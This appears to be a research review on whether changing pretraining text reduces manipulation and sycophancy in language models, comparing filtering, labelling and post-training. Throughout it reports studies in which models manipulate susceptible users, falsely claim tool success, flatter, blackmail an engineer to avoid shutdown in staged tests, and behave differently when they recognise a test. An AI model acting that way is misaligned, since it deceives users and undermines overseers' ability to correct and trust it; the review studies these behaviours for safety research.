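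The smallest models did better when trained on most of the filtered versions. Among models with at least 330 million parameters, those trained on the unfiltered text eventually predicted text better than all the others. Large models even improved when trained on documents whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order. With larger samples of text, it took more computation before the unfiltered version gave better results. Extrapolating to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of it would become better than using one standard filter at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for current frontier pretraining, though they cite a forecast that runs will reach a tenth of that size by 2030.

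The researchers tested the models' capabilities by measuring how well they predicted three collections of cleaned or educational text and by running a few reasoning tests. Being good at predicting blackmail letters would not lower a model's scores on these tests. The researchers did no post-training and did not test how the models treat people.

Their own explanation suggests that manipulative text is a different problem from junk text. A large model can tolerate shuffled documents because it can tell them apart from normal ones and handle them separately. Bad data does lasting harm when it follows a normal beginning with a wrong continuation, as in many repetitions of "The capital of France is Copenhagen". A guilt trip is also a wrong continuation for a developer who wants an honest assistant, because the request before it may look like any other.

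Mohri and colleagues also derive that filtering helps when the filter keeps a smaller share of the wrong continuations than of the right ones. For the invented corpus after filtering, their formula gives the same 12% coercion rate as the earlier tally. The formula assumes that the model weighs similar examples, much as the perfect imitator does.

The result does give a reason to label manipulative passages or add honest ones instead of filtering aggressively. If large models can learn something even from shuffled text, they lose something whenever a filter deletes a harmless passage by mistake.

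### Learning manipulation from users' approval

Companies have reasons to train assistants directly on users' ratings, which track satisfaction and cost nothing to collect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what this could do to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, who gave its answers a thumbs up or down. The researchers then trained it on those ratings before the next round.

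Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to encourage simulated therapy clients who said they wanted to use drugs or steal. A booking assistant learned to claim success when its tool had failed, because the user could not see the error. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful under this training.

The model also learned to target users who were susceptible to manipulation. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users were susceptible, meaning they gave positive ratings to harmful answers. The model encouraged those users' worst impulses and gave the others sound advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

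A clean pretraining corpus would not remove this incentive. But the experiment also counts against relying on correction after pretraining, because neither of the two corrections the researchers tried was reliable. Mixing in safety data, at up to 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to screen out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of the trip.

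Williams and colleagues used no real users, and they call their advice setting unrealistic. They also did not vary the pretraining data, so the experiment cannot show whether a model pretrained on a cleaner corpus would have learned to manipulate more slowly. A later paper, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), describes misalignment that emerges under a different incentive, competition for audiences.

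### Where sycophancy begins

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, has been studied for longer than other forms of manipulation, and researchers have long disagreed about its origin. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that training on human preferences neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people often prefer agreeable answers, and preference training became the usual explanation for sycophancy.

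Yao and colleagues argue that the two camps measured different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models, from pretrained to finished. Every pretrained model shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and did so more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Post-training was mostly responsible for models giving up an answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" Pretrained models largely kept their answers, and every post-trained version gave up its answer more often than the pretrained model it came from.

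This seems to conflict with Huang and Cai's finding that models usually yield even before post-training. But they planted the model's first answer instead of letting it choose, and a model may defend a planted answer less firmly than its own. In their data, post-training made some models yield more and others less. It also largely determined which questions a finished model would yield on, and the pretrained model's behaviour did little to predict them.

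Preference training may not be the main cause of sycophancy within post-training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open model families at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On a test of social flattery, which covers behaviors such as validating the user's feelings and avoiding direct guidance, pretrained models scored 41% to 53% and fine-tuned ones about 75% to 84%.

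Some flattery probably comes from the example conversations that developers use to teach a model to be an assistant, so filtering novels and forum threads would not remove it. But a developer who plans to correct the model with more example conversations has to check those for flattery too. Human raters' preferences may still be an indirect cause because, as Yang and colleagues note, models that had been through preference training wrote many of the examples.

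### Inherited habits and rewards together

The evidence that post-training causes manipulation does not make the pretrained model's habits irrelevant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how the two combine. In the idealised form of reward training, the finished model gives an answer y to a prompt x with probability

P_after(y | x) ∝ P_before(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)),

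where r is the reward and β is how hard the training pushes. If every coercive answer earns Δ more reward than every other answer, then

odds of coercion after = odds before × exp(βΔ).

Pretraining sets the initial odds of a manipulative response, and the reward in later training multiplies or divides those odds. The table shows this for three starting rates, including the rates for the invented corpus before and after filtering.

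| Coercion rate before reward training | Reward divides the odds by 5 | Reward multiplies the odds by 5 | Reward multiplies the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (unfiltered) | 12% | 77% | 99% |
| 12% (filtered) | 3% | 41% | 93% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 5% | 50% |

A better starting model helps when the reward discourages coercion or mildly encourages it, but helps much less when the reward strongly encourages it. Williams and colleagues probably saw something like the last column, since their model behaved well in nearly all the settings before training. Real training can depart from this formula, particularly when it runs for a long time and is only weakly constrained to stay close to the starting model.

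In practice, training on rewards can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on the prompt. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers to prompts in which a user states a false belief. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user earned a higher average reward than answers that corrected the mistake. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the best-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop post-training from making the model more sycophantic than it was before. Even if this works perfectly, the model keeps whatever sycophancy it had before reward training.

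### Cost and speed

The practical argument for post-training is that developers can repeat it. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI training, and their models were small. For Olmo 3, post-training took about a fifth as long as everything before it. Google DeepMind spent weeks on trial and error with synthetic documents, which would have been impractical if every attempt had needed a new pretraining run.

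Some problems also appear only after release. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. A new pretraining run would take too long to fix a fault like that. Many developers also build on models that someone else pretrained. The developers of Tülu 3, one of the model families that Yang and colleagues tested, started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and had no control over its pretraining data.

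Computation is a much weaker objection to changes near the end of pretraining. If computation rises in proportion to tokens, the extra billion tokens that gave Tice and colleagues most of their benefit took about 36 processor-hours, though the developer must also redo post-training on the new base model. A company that pretrains new models regularly can include a filter or labels in the next run for little extra computation. The main drawback is having to wait for another run if the change turns out badly, so it makes sense to try changes late in pretraining first and move only the successful ones into the main corpus.

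## Whether the experiments measure manipulation

Most of the experiments on both sides of this dispute did not measure manipulation. No published study appears to have filtered, labelled or upsampled pretraining text by how manipulative it is and then tested whether the model manipulates people. The closest studies sorted text by toxicity, general harmfulness or whether it mentions AI. How well their results apply to guilt trips and false urgency depends on how closely the outcomes they measured resemble an assistant pressuring a user.

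### The measures used so far

| Outcome measure | Example | Does the model influence a user? | Several turns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of generated text | Korbak and colleagues | Rarely | No |
| Weapons knowledge | O'Brien and colleagues | No | No |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Maini and colleagues | No, the user wants the harmful text | No |
| Choice between two described actions | Tice and colleagues | Only in the description | No |
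| Giving up an answer when the user objects | Yao and colleagues | Yes, by pleasing them | One objection |
| Blackmail in a staged plot | OpenAI | No, the target is a character | Varies |

Toxicity is a poor stand-in for manipulation because much manipulation is polite. In *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on seven existing datasets of toxic speech and mental-health posts, then tested how well the models detected manipulation in film dialogue. None of these datasets made the larger model notably better than prompting alone. Prompted models also tended to call a conversation manipulative just because it contained swearing.

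Weapons knowledge is even further from manipulation, because a good assistant should know a great deal about manipulation but rarely use it. A filter that lowers scores on a knowledge test may therefore remove knowledge that a developer wants the model to keep.

The two-choice scenarios come closer to measuring manipulation, because they concern what an AI would do and include deception and sycophancy. Tice and colleagues asked each question in eight formats, with the options in both orders, so a quirk of wording is unlikely to explain their results. But choosing between written options is very different from conversation, where nobody asks an assistant to choose between "make her feel guilty" and "accept her refusal". A model could answer every such question correctly and still wear a user down over ten mild messages.

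Staged blackmail tests whether a model will make a threat that nobody suggested. In Anthropic's version, a model that manages a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. However, Akbulut and colleagues would class blackmail as coercion, and the scenario gives the model a motive, a secret and a deadline. An assistant that tries to stop a customer from cancelling may have only a sales target in its instructions or a habit of saying whatever keeps people talking.

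The results on the invented corpus show that one of the two behaviours can change a lot without the other. Setting all the added honest passages in shutdown scenes made coercion rare in those scenes but had no effect in others. A blackmail test would have shown only the improvement.

### Why manipulation is harder to label

A reader can usually recognise an insult from the words alone, but whether urgency is false depends on facts outside the text, as with the earlier warning about losing a flat. Intent is just as hard to judge from the text. Someone who warns a friend that her new boyfriend is bad news may be worried about her or may want to isolate her.

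The relationship matters too. "I'll be lonely when you go" is ordinary from a grandmother to a visiting grandson, but it is pressure from a companion chatbot to a user who is closing the app. Some manipulation also exists only as a pattern. Asking a customer once whether they are sure is polite, but asking for the sixth time is not, even in the same words.

This complicates the methods that act on training text. Korbak and colleagues scored single sentences, which works for insults, but a classifier for manipulation would need to read the whole exchange. The corpus often contains only part of it. A scam email may appear without the reply, or a forum quarrel may start halfway through.

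There is also no single definition of manipulation to use for labeling. Wang and colleagues define mental manipulation as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state for the manipulator's benefit, and they list "persuasion or seduction" among its techniques. Akbulut and colleagues consider whether the influence bypasses the other person's reasoning. A father who invents a scandal to get his daughter away from a violent partner manipulates her under the second definition but arguably not under the first. An honest fundraiser who works on commission may be manipulative under the first but not the second. Filters trained on these two definitions would therefore remove different books from the pretraining data.

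### Datasets and classifiers

Wang and colleagues built the best-documented dataset from film scripts. They filtered the scripts with a list of 175 key phrases and a classifier, then had three students judge each remaining dialogue. All three agreed on whether the dialogue was manipulative in 2,915 of the final 4,000 dialogues (73%). Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.596. This is moderate agreement, and Wang and colleagues expected no better because the judgement is so subjective.

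They then tested classifiers on the dialogues where the students had been unanimous, which should be easier. The last column of the table follows approximately from the precision and recall they report.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Manipulative dialogues caught | Harmless dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every dialogue | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no examples | 66% | 68% | about 41% |
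| GPT-4 Turbo, three examples | 72% | 79% | about 44% |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on the dataset | 77% | 84% | about 39% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the dataset | 77% | 90% | about 55% |

About seven in ten of these dialogues are manipulative, so flagging every one would have beaten GPT-4 Turbo without examples. The fine-tuned Llama model did best overall but still flagged two in five of the harmless dialogues.

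The earlier calculations for the invented corpus assumed a classifier that catches 80% of coercive passages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. With the Llama model's error rates, filtering would lower coercion among the AI passages from 40% to about 15%, close to the earlier 12%. But it would delete about 345 of the 885 harmless passages instead of about 44, which is a reason to prefer labelling or rewriting passages over deleting them.

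These figures are probably too pessimistic for a filter built today, because the models are old and Wang and colleagues had already removed most of the obviously harmless dialogues, leaving the hard cases. But manipulation is much rarer in ordinary text than in this dataset, so false alarms make up more of what a classifier flags. When GPT-4 Turbo searched the original film dialogues, Wang and colleagues checked 1,378 that it had flagged and found that only 464 were manipulative. A better model also would not help with the 27% of dialogues on which the students disagreed, because there is no agreed answer for a classifier to learn.

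Film characters also don't talk like most people. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) therefore takes its dialogues from reality shows, with several speakers in each conversation. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025) introduces 5,000 dialogues from web videos, including interviews and group discussions, and compares them with an earlier set of 1,038 from courtrooms. These are all spoken conversations, but someone filtering a pretraining corpus would also need to know how a classifier performs on written text such as scam emails, sales pages and forum threads.

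### Tests of manipulative assistants

Tests of finished assistants come much closer to measuring manipulation. *DarkBench* (2025) covers six "dark patterns", a term from software design for features that trick or pressure users. They include sycophancy and tactics for keeping a user in the conversation. The benchmark has 660 prompts intended to draw out these patterns, some written by hand and the rest generated by language models. Fourteen models answered them, and another model judged the answers. The test is quick to repeat, but a single adversarial prompt cannot show pressure building up over a conversation.

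*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants in four-turn conversations. Its 1,000 scenarios, mostly written with the help of a language model, covered topics such as emotional support, shopping and life decisions. The assistant received an objective that the user couldn't see. GPT-4o played the user, and a version of GPT-4o then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies, including false urgency, emotional blackmail and encouraging dependency. Four assistants averaged above 30 out of a possible 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although its general ability is similar.

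Dependency and emotional blackmail appeared mainly in the later turns, after the assistant had reframed the user's problem, which is a good reason to run longer tests.

The total score is harder to trust. Yue and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V3.2 with instructions to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. Its scores for dependency and emotional blackmail fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points, but its scores for obfuscation, "strategic sandbagging" and some other strategies rose, which Yue and colleagues suggest may reflect cautious phrasing. Sandbagging was one of the three most common strategies across all the models, and simulated users resisted influence slightly better where it was more common. Part of a high total may therefore come from hedging. A developer comparing two training corpora should look at the scores for guilt, urgency and dependency separately.

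In the most careful study, Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India either talk to Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards about a policy, an investment or a food supplement. In the policy conversations, a judge model looked for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the developers' prompt instructed Gemini to use manipulative techniques, and in 8.8% when the prompt only gave it a hidden goal. Even the lower figure doesn't quite measure unprompted behaviour, because Gemini still had instructions to win the participant over.

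The study measured both manipulation and whether users changed their minds, and more manipulation did not reliably change more minds. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the model maligned some group. A test that records only whether users change their minds would therefore miss some manipulation and penalise good arguments.

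Its judge had the same trouble as the students with the film dialogues. It agreed with experts 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but with human raters 57.3% of the time on a set of difficult cases. When experts labelled a few of the difficult cases, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 at chance, was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with laypeople. So there was hardly any shared standard for measuring manipulation in subtle cases.

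The laboratories' formal safety thresholds concern how well a model can manipulate people, rather than how often it does. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its threshold for harmful manipulation as a way to track capabilities that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* lists it under misuse, alongside cyberattacks. Anthropic's influence-campaign test also measures capability. An assistant could score high on such a test without ever pressuring a customer.

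Models also increasingly recognise tests. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge found that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this changes the model's behaviour. This is a particular concern for research on pretraining data, because documents about AI safety may teach a model what safety tests look like. A model trained on them could behave better in tests without behaving better elsewhere, though this seems less likely for small models like those of Tice and colleagues.

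### A direct experiment

None of these tests can show what the training text contributed, because they compare finished models whose developers publish little about their training data. To find out, researchers would need to train models that differ only in how manipulative text was handled in their training data. The models of Tice and colleagues are a good template. They all have the same architecture and post-training, and the ones given synthetic documents were trained on only about 1% more text.

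The researchers would start with one classifier that reads whole exchanges. They would check it against human labels on ordinary web text, fix its threshold before training and use it for every model. If they used two classifiers, a difference between filtering and labelling might only reflect a difference between the classifiers. They would then prepare five corpora.

| Corpus | Flagged passages | Everything else |
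|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Stay as they are | Stays as it is |
| Filtered | Make way for harmless passages of the same kind | Stays as it is |
| Labelled | Follow a "bad" token | Follows a "good" token |
| Rewritten | Keep the scene, but the speaker asks openly | Stays as it is |
| Upsampled | Stay as they are | Random passages make way for examples of honest influence |

Replacing a scam email with another email, rather than an encyclopedia article, keeps the filtered corpus from losing a whole genre. With more money, the researchers could split the last corpus into one with honest people and one with documents about honest AIs, which would also help to estimate w, the weight a model gives to text about AIs. Post-training should be identical for all models, except that the labelled model's data must include its good token throughout, or the model will revert to how it behaves without the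 token.

Each finished model would then hold conversations under three sets of instructions. Instructions with no special goal test its default behaviour. Instructions with a hidden goal, such as keeping subscribers from cancelling, test how it behaves when it has a reason to manipulate. Explicit instructions to manipulate test its ability to do so, which the developer may or may not want to reduce.

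Simulated users can supply most of these conversations. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the same simulated user, with fixed settings, talks to every model, which keeps the conversations comparable even though the user adapts to what each model writes. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) saves an assistant's first reply and continues from it with different simulated users. Researchers could use this method to test whether a model pressures a lonely user more than a confident one, as the assistant trained by Williams and colleagues learned to do with susceptible users.

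Simulated users are still a weak substitute for people. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in conversations with simulated participants than with real ones. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that a new simulator trained to resemble real users produced valid conversations for 46.2% of tasks, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. The researchers should therefore repeat the main comparisons with real participants. They could use Akbulut and colleagues' invented funds and supplements, so that participants don't risk real losses, and explain afterwards what the model was doing.

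The classifier that sorted the corpus should not also judge these conversations. If it misses quiet reproach in the corpus, the filtered model will learn quiet reproach, and the classifier will miss it again in the model's conversations. Human raters who don't know which model wrote a conversation should check a sample.

Judges' errors also make differences harder to see. The accuracy, precision and recall that Akbulut and colleagues report for clear cases imply that their judge flags about 5% of harmless responses, if all three figures come from one pooled set. Its recall is 94%, so

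observed rate = 0.94 × true rate + 0.05 × (1 − true rate).

Suppose filtering halves the true rate of manipulation from 4% to 2%. The judge would report a fall from 8.6% to 6.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 3,500 independent responses from each model, compared with about 1,100 if the judge made no mistakes. Responses from one conversation are not independent, so the number of conversations matters more than the number of messages.

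Testing one model in thousands of conversations doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs on the same corpus. Training three models on each corpus would mean 15 runs, or roughly 300,000 H100 hours if each run took as long as those of Tice and colleagues. Changing the data only in midtraining would take far less compute and would be a sensible first attempt.

The experiments need to test what a model knows about manipulation separately from how it behaves. *HRGuard* (2026) shows one way to do this. Its 1,000 five-turn dialogues include some in which a person asks an assistant to interpret repeated pressure from someone else, identify what is unsafe about it and plan protective steps. Half of the dialogues paraphrase the other half, so the researchers can see whether a model recognises the manipulation or only familiar wording.

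The researchers should also run the old tests, including toxicity scores and two-choice scenarios, on all 15 models. If the models ranked in nearly the same order on those tests as in the conversations, the existing experiments would be much better evidence about manipulation and would not need to be repeated.

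## Whether the effects last longer than those of fine-tuning

Even if the direct experiment succeeded, and models trained on labelled or supplemented text put less pressure on their users, a developer would still want to know how long the improvement would last. The model will go through weeks of post-training, customers may fine-tune it on their own transcripts, and people will use it in situations that no developer anticipated. Proponents of changing the pretraining text expect the effects to survive all this better than those of fine-tuning.

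Researchers use words such as "durable" and "robust" for at least three properties. An effect can survive harmless further training, for instance on mathematics problems. It can survive opposing training, in which some of the new examples show the behaviour the developer wanted to remove. It can also hold, without any further training, in situations that the earlier training did not cover. An effect can have one of these properties and lack another, and the studies disagree partly because they tested different ones.

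### Unfamiliar situations

The fullest evidence comes from an attempt to stop Claude from blackmailing people. In a staged scenario in Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude 4 models sometimes threatened an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of ordinary chat without tools such as an email account. In the blackmail scenario, the model therefore fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. One sign of this is that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The paper also considered whether the training for good behaviour had accidentally rewarded such conduct, or whether a habit from another part of training had spread, and concluded that neither was the main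 cause.

Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) of situations like those in the tests, in which an assistant could reach its goal by unethical means and declined to. Training on them reduced the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The researchers then generated the answers again with extra instructions, for example to respect established rules and be open about uncertainty, and deleted those instructions before training. In the new answers, the assistant tended to explain its ethical reasons instead of just passing over the bad option, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. With 85 million tokens of such transcripts, it fell to about 1%.

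Three million tokens of advice chats worked as well as the 85 million tokens of test-like transcripts. In these chats, the user faces the dilemma, such as whether to evade oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives advice but never has the chance to blackmail anyone. The advice chats also gave the best overall result on a broad automated audit of misbehaviour. Much of the benefit came from a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

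These chats are fine-tuning data, so the result is evidence that good fine-tuning can improve behaviour in situations far from its own examples. Fine-tuning on scenarios that resemble the test is less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost stopped blackmailing, but in situations far from that training it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 does. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) also reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour outside the subjects used in training, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

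Training on documents also improved behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on texts about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, followed by a small amount of general chat. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although neither the constitution nor the stories dealt with the blackmail plot. (The 22% in the earlier experiments is an average over three tests, so it is not comparable with these figures.) Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories show an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and narrate its thoughts. This may be why they did better than the stories that Tice and colleagues tried, which were mostly scenery and mild moral problems.

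Models did not fully connect the documents with the character they play, though. After this training, they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they think themselves. This difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

Documents and demonstrations seem to work best together. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two 32-billion-parameter models on documents explaining a specification about self-preservation, then on single-turn conversations that followed it. They tested the models as email agents who learn that they may be replaced. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Conversations with written-out reasoning, but no documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. With documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same result. But on one of the two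 models, conversations with reasoning worked as well once there were enough of them, so the documents may mainly reduce the number of conversations needed.

Baines and colleagues tested how well documents teach a model a rule that its fine-tuning never demonstrates. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, whose clauses concern qualifications and fair turns, or pick the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on examples in which five of the seven clauses decided the choice. When one of the other two clauses decided the choice, the model followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model whose documents were unrelated text. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the documents raised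 the rate only from 26% to 37%.

That gain is real, but it is a weak safeguard because examples can't cover every form of manipulation. If an assistant has seen examples of honest deadlines but has only read that it should not exploit guilt, a gain of this size would still leave a lot of guilt-tripping.

### Alignment elasticity

Even a change that carries over well may not survive further training. The best-known explanation is alignment elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to drift back towards its pretrained behaviour when it trains on something else. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and divided elasticity into two effects. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour. Rebound means that the more thoroughly fine-tuning has changed a model, the faster it returns to that behaviour when later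 training pushes the other way.

Their theory treats a language model as a compressor. A model that predicts a text well can also store it in few bits, so its training loss measures how badly it compresses the data. Let D₁ be the pretraining corpus, D₂ the much smaller set of examples used to correct the model, and D₃ a small further dataset. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses D₁ and D₂. Ji and colleagues derive that, as D₃ grows,

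dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|.

Both measures get worse, but the one for the correction data gets worse about k times as fast, up to a constant factor, where k is the size of the pretraining corpus divided by the size of the correction data. If the pretraining corpus is a thousand times the size of the correction data, the correction erodes roughly a thousand times faster than the pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, with dataset size corresponding to stiffness. The same force pulls on both springs, and the softer one stretches more.

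To test resistance, they fine-tuned three Llama models and saved three snapshots of each along the way. In every comparison, training a later snapshot on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, so the lower figures might partly mean that earlier snapshots write more predictable text.

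The test of rebound is more convincing. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe answers or negative reviews. The models trained on the most safe or positive examples scored best at first, but their scores fell fastest in the second round and levelled off at the lowest point. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models pretrained on more text.

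If models revert towards their pretrained behaviour, it makes sense to improve that behaviour, and Tice and colleagues cite this elasticity as a reason to act on the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues call cleaning that data effective but not cost-effective. Their experiments show that models revert, but do not compare models pretrained on different kinds of text, so it remains open whether a cleaner corpus would give models better behaviour to revert to.

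The theory also implies that later training should easily erode the effects of documents added in midtraining. At 190 million tokens, the documents are a small dataset, equal to about 0.003% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining. Only text spread through pretraining in large amounts would strongly resist later training.

But dataset size cannot be the whole explanation. The theorem describes a model that fits all three datasets at once, while real models train on them in sequence and the latest examples have an outsized influence. The theorem also assumes a particular shape for the distribution of text, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the framework to individual training examples, so it considers more than the amount of data.

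### Harmless further training

The effects of changing pretraining data have survived some ordinary training. Among the models Sam and colleagues trained, those that got safety text after the first fifth of pretraining stayed the safest after further training on mathematics. Tice and colleagues trained a model on documents about well-behaved AIs, and after the same post-training as their other models, it still chose the bad option in only 9% of scenarios. In the quarantine experiment of O'Brien and colleagues, a model learned from documents to associate unsafe behaviour with a special token. It then trained on 200,000 ordinary conversations (about 258 million tokens) that never mentioned the special token, and what it had learned still affected how it responded to later harmful fine-tuning.

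Other effects faded quickly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents about animals lost their advantage over question-and-answer data within about 5,000 unrelated examples. Baines and colleagues saw a similar loss in a second invented setting, a dialect called "Python 4" in which, for example, every line ends with two semicolons. The models trained first on documents about the dialect, then on a small set of examples, nine in ten of which were solutions in Python 4. These solutions used four of the dialect's rules and omitted four others. The table shows how often the models followed the four omitted rules on problems designed to call for them.

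| Model and size of the Python 4 documents | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters, 22 million tokens | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| 31 billion parameters, 56 million tokens | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| 110 billion parameters, 200 million tokens | 75% | 68% | 50% |

The largest model kept the most of the gain from documents, but it had also trained on the most text. When every model trained on the same 40 million tokens, the largest followed the rules 10.5% of the time after 1,024 examples and the smallest 8.4%. The gain therefore seems to depend on how much text a model trains on, and it shrinks when later training covers only part of what the documents taught.

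Reinforcement learning matters more than any of this for commercial assistants, because developers now do so much of it. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning in environments that reward harmlessness to continue training four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on the constitutional documents. The advantage from the documents persisted, and alignment kept improving. But the reinforcement learning rewarded the same qualities that the documents promote, so the experiment shows that the two work well together and is weaker evidence about what would happen under rewards for finishing tasks or closing sales. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

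The documents worked less well when OpenAI followed them with reasoning training. OpenAI trained one copy of its model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens), another on as many documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third on none. After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, all three were equally capable.

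Even on the scenarios in the documents, the gaps between the models were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and they disappeared as the tests became less like those scenarios. Only two of seven chat tests showed a clear difference between good and bad documents. Good documents worked better on the blackmail scenario, but bad documents worked better on a test of concern for people's well-being. OpenAI also tested the models as agents, to see whether they would secretly break rules or cheat on coding problems with no honest solution. Averaged over these agent tests, the three models did not differ significantly. Reinforcement learning changed the results more than the documents did, and scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as it went on.

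The blackmail result is encouraging but limited evidence about manipulation, because it comes from one scenario about a threat. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that documents about AI safety might make a model better at recognising when it is being tested.

Baines and colleagues found a similar weakness in the charter experiment when they used reinforcement learning instead of supervised examples. They trained on voyages where the charter and the lowest price point to the same crew, so the reward favoured neither motive. After this training, a model that had read the charter documents chose the cheapest crew slightly more than half the time when it answered without written reasoning, and it differed from the control by only 8 percentage points. With reasoning switched on, the model often used the charter's criteria to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting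 the charter word for word, and then took the cheapest one left. The researchers could not tell whether the model had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them.

### Training that pulls the other way

Opposing examples weakened the effects far more. In the main version of the charter experiment, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's crew was also the cheapest. They tested it on voyages where the charter's crew was not the cheapest. They repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured one motive over the other. The table shows how often the model picked the charter's crew.

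| Documents in midtraining | All examples fit both motives | 164 favour the cheapest crew | 164 favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About clerks who follow the charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| About clerks who maximise profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

In the first column, the documents have a strong effect, 53 percentage points above the control. With 164 contrary examples, that advantage shrinks to 8 points. Increasing the charter documents from 190 million tokens to a billion raised the 13% only to 17%. The documents about profit gave more resistance to charter examples, with 38% against 77% for the control, but Baines and colleagues found no other clear case of resistance.

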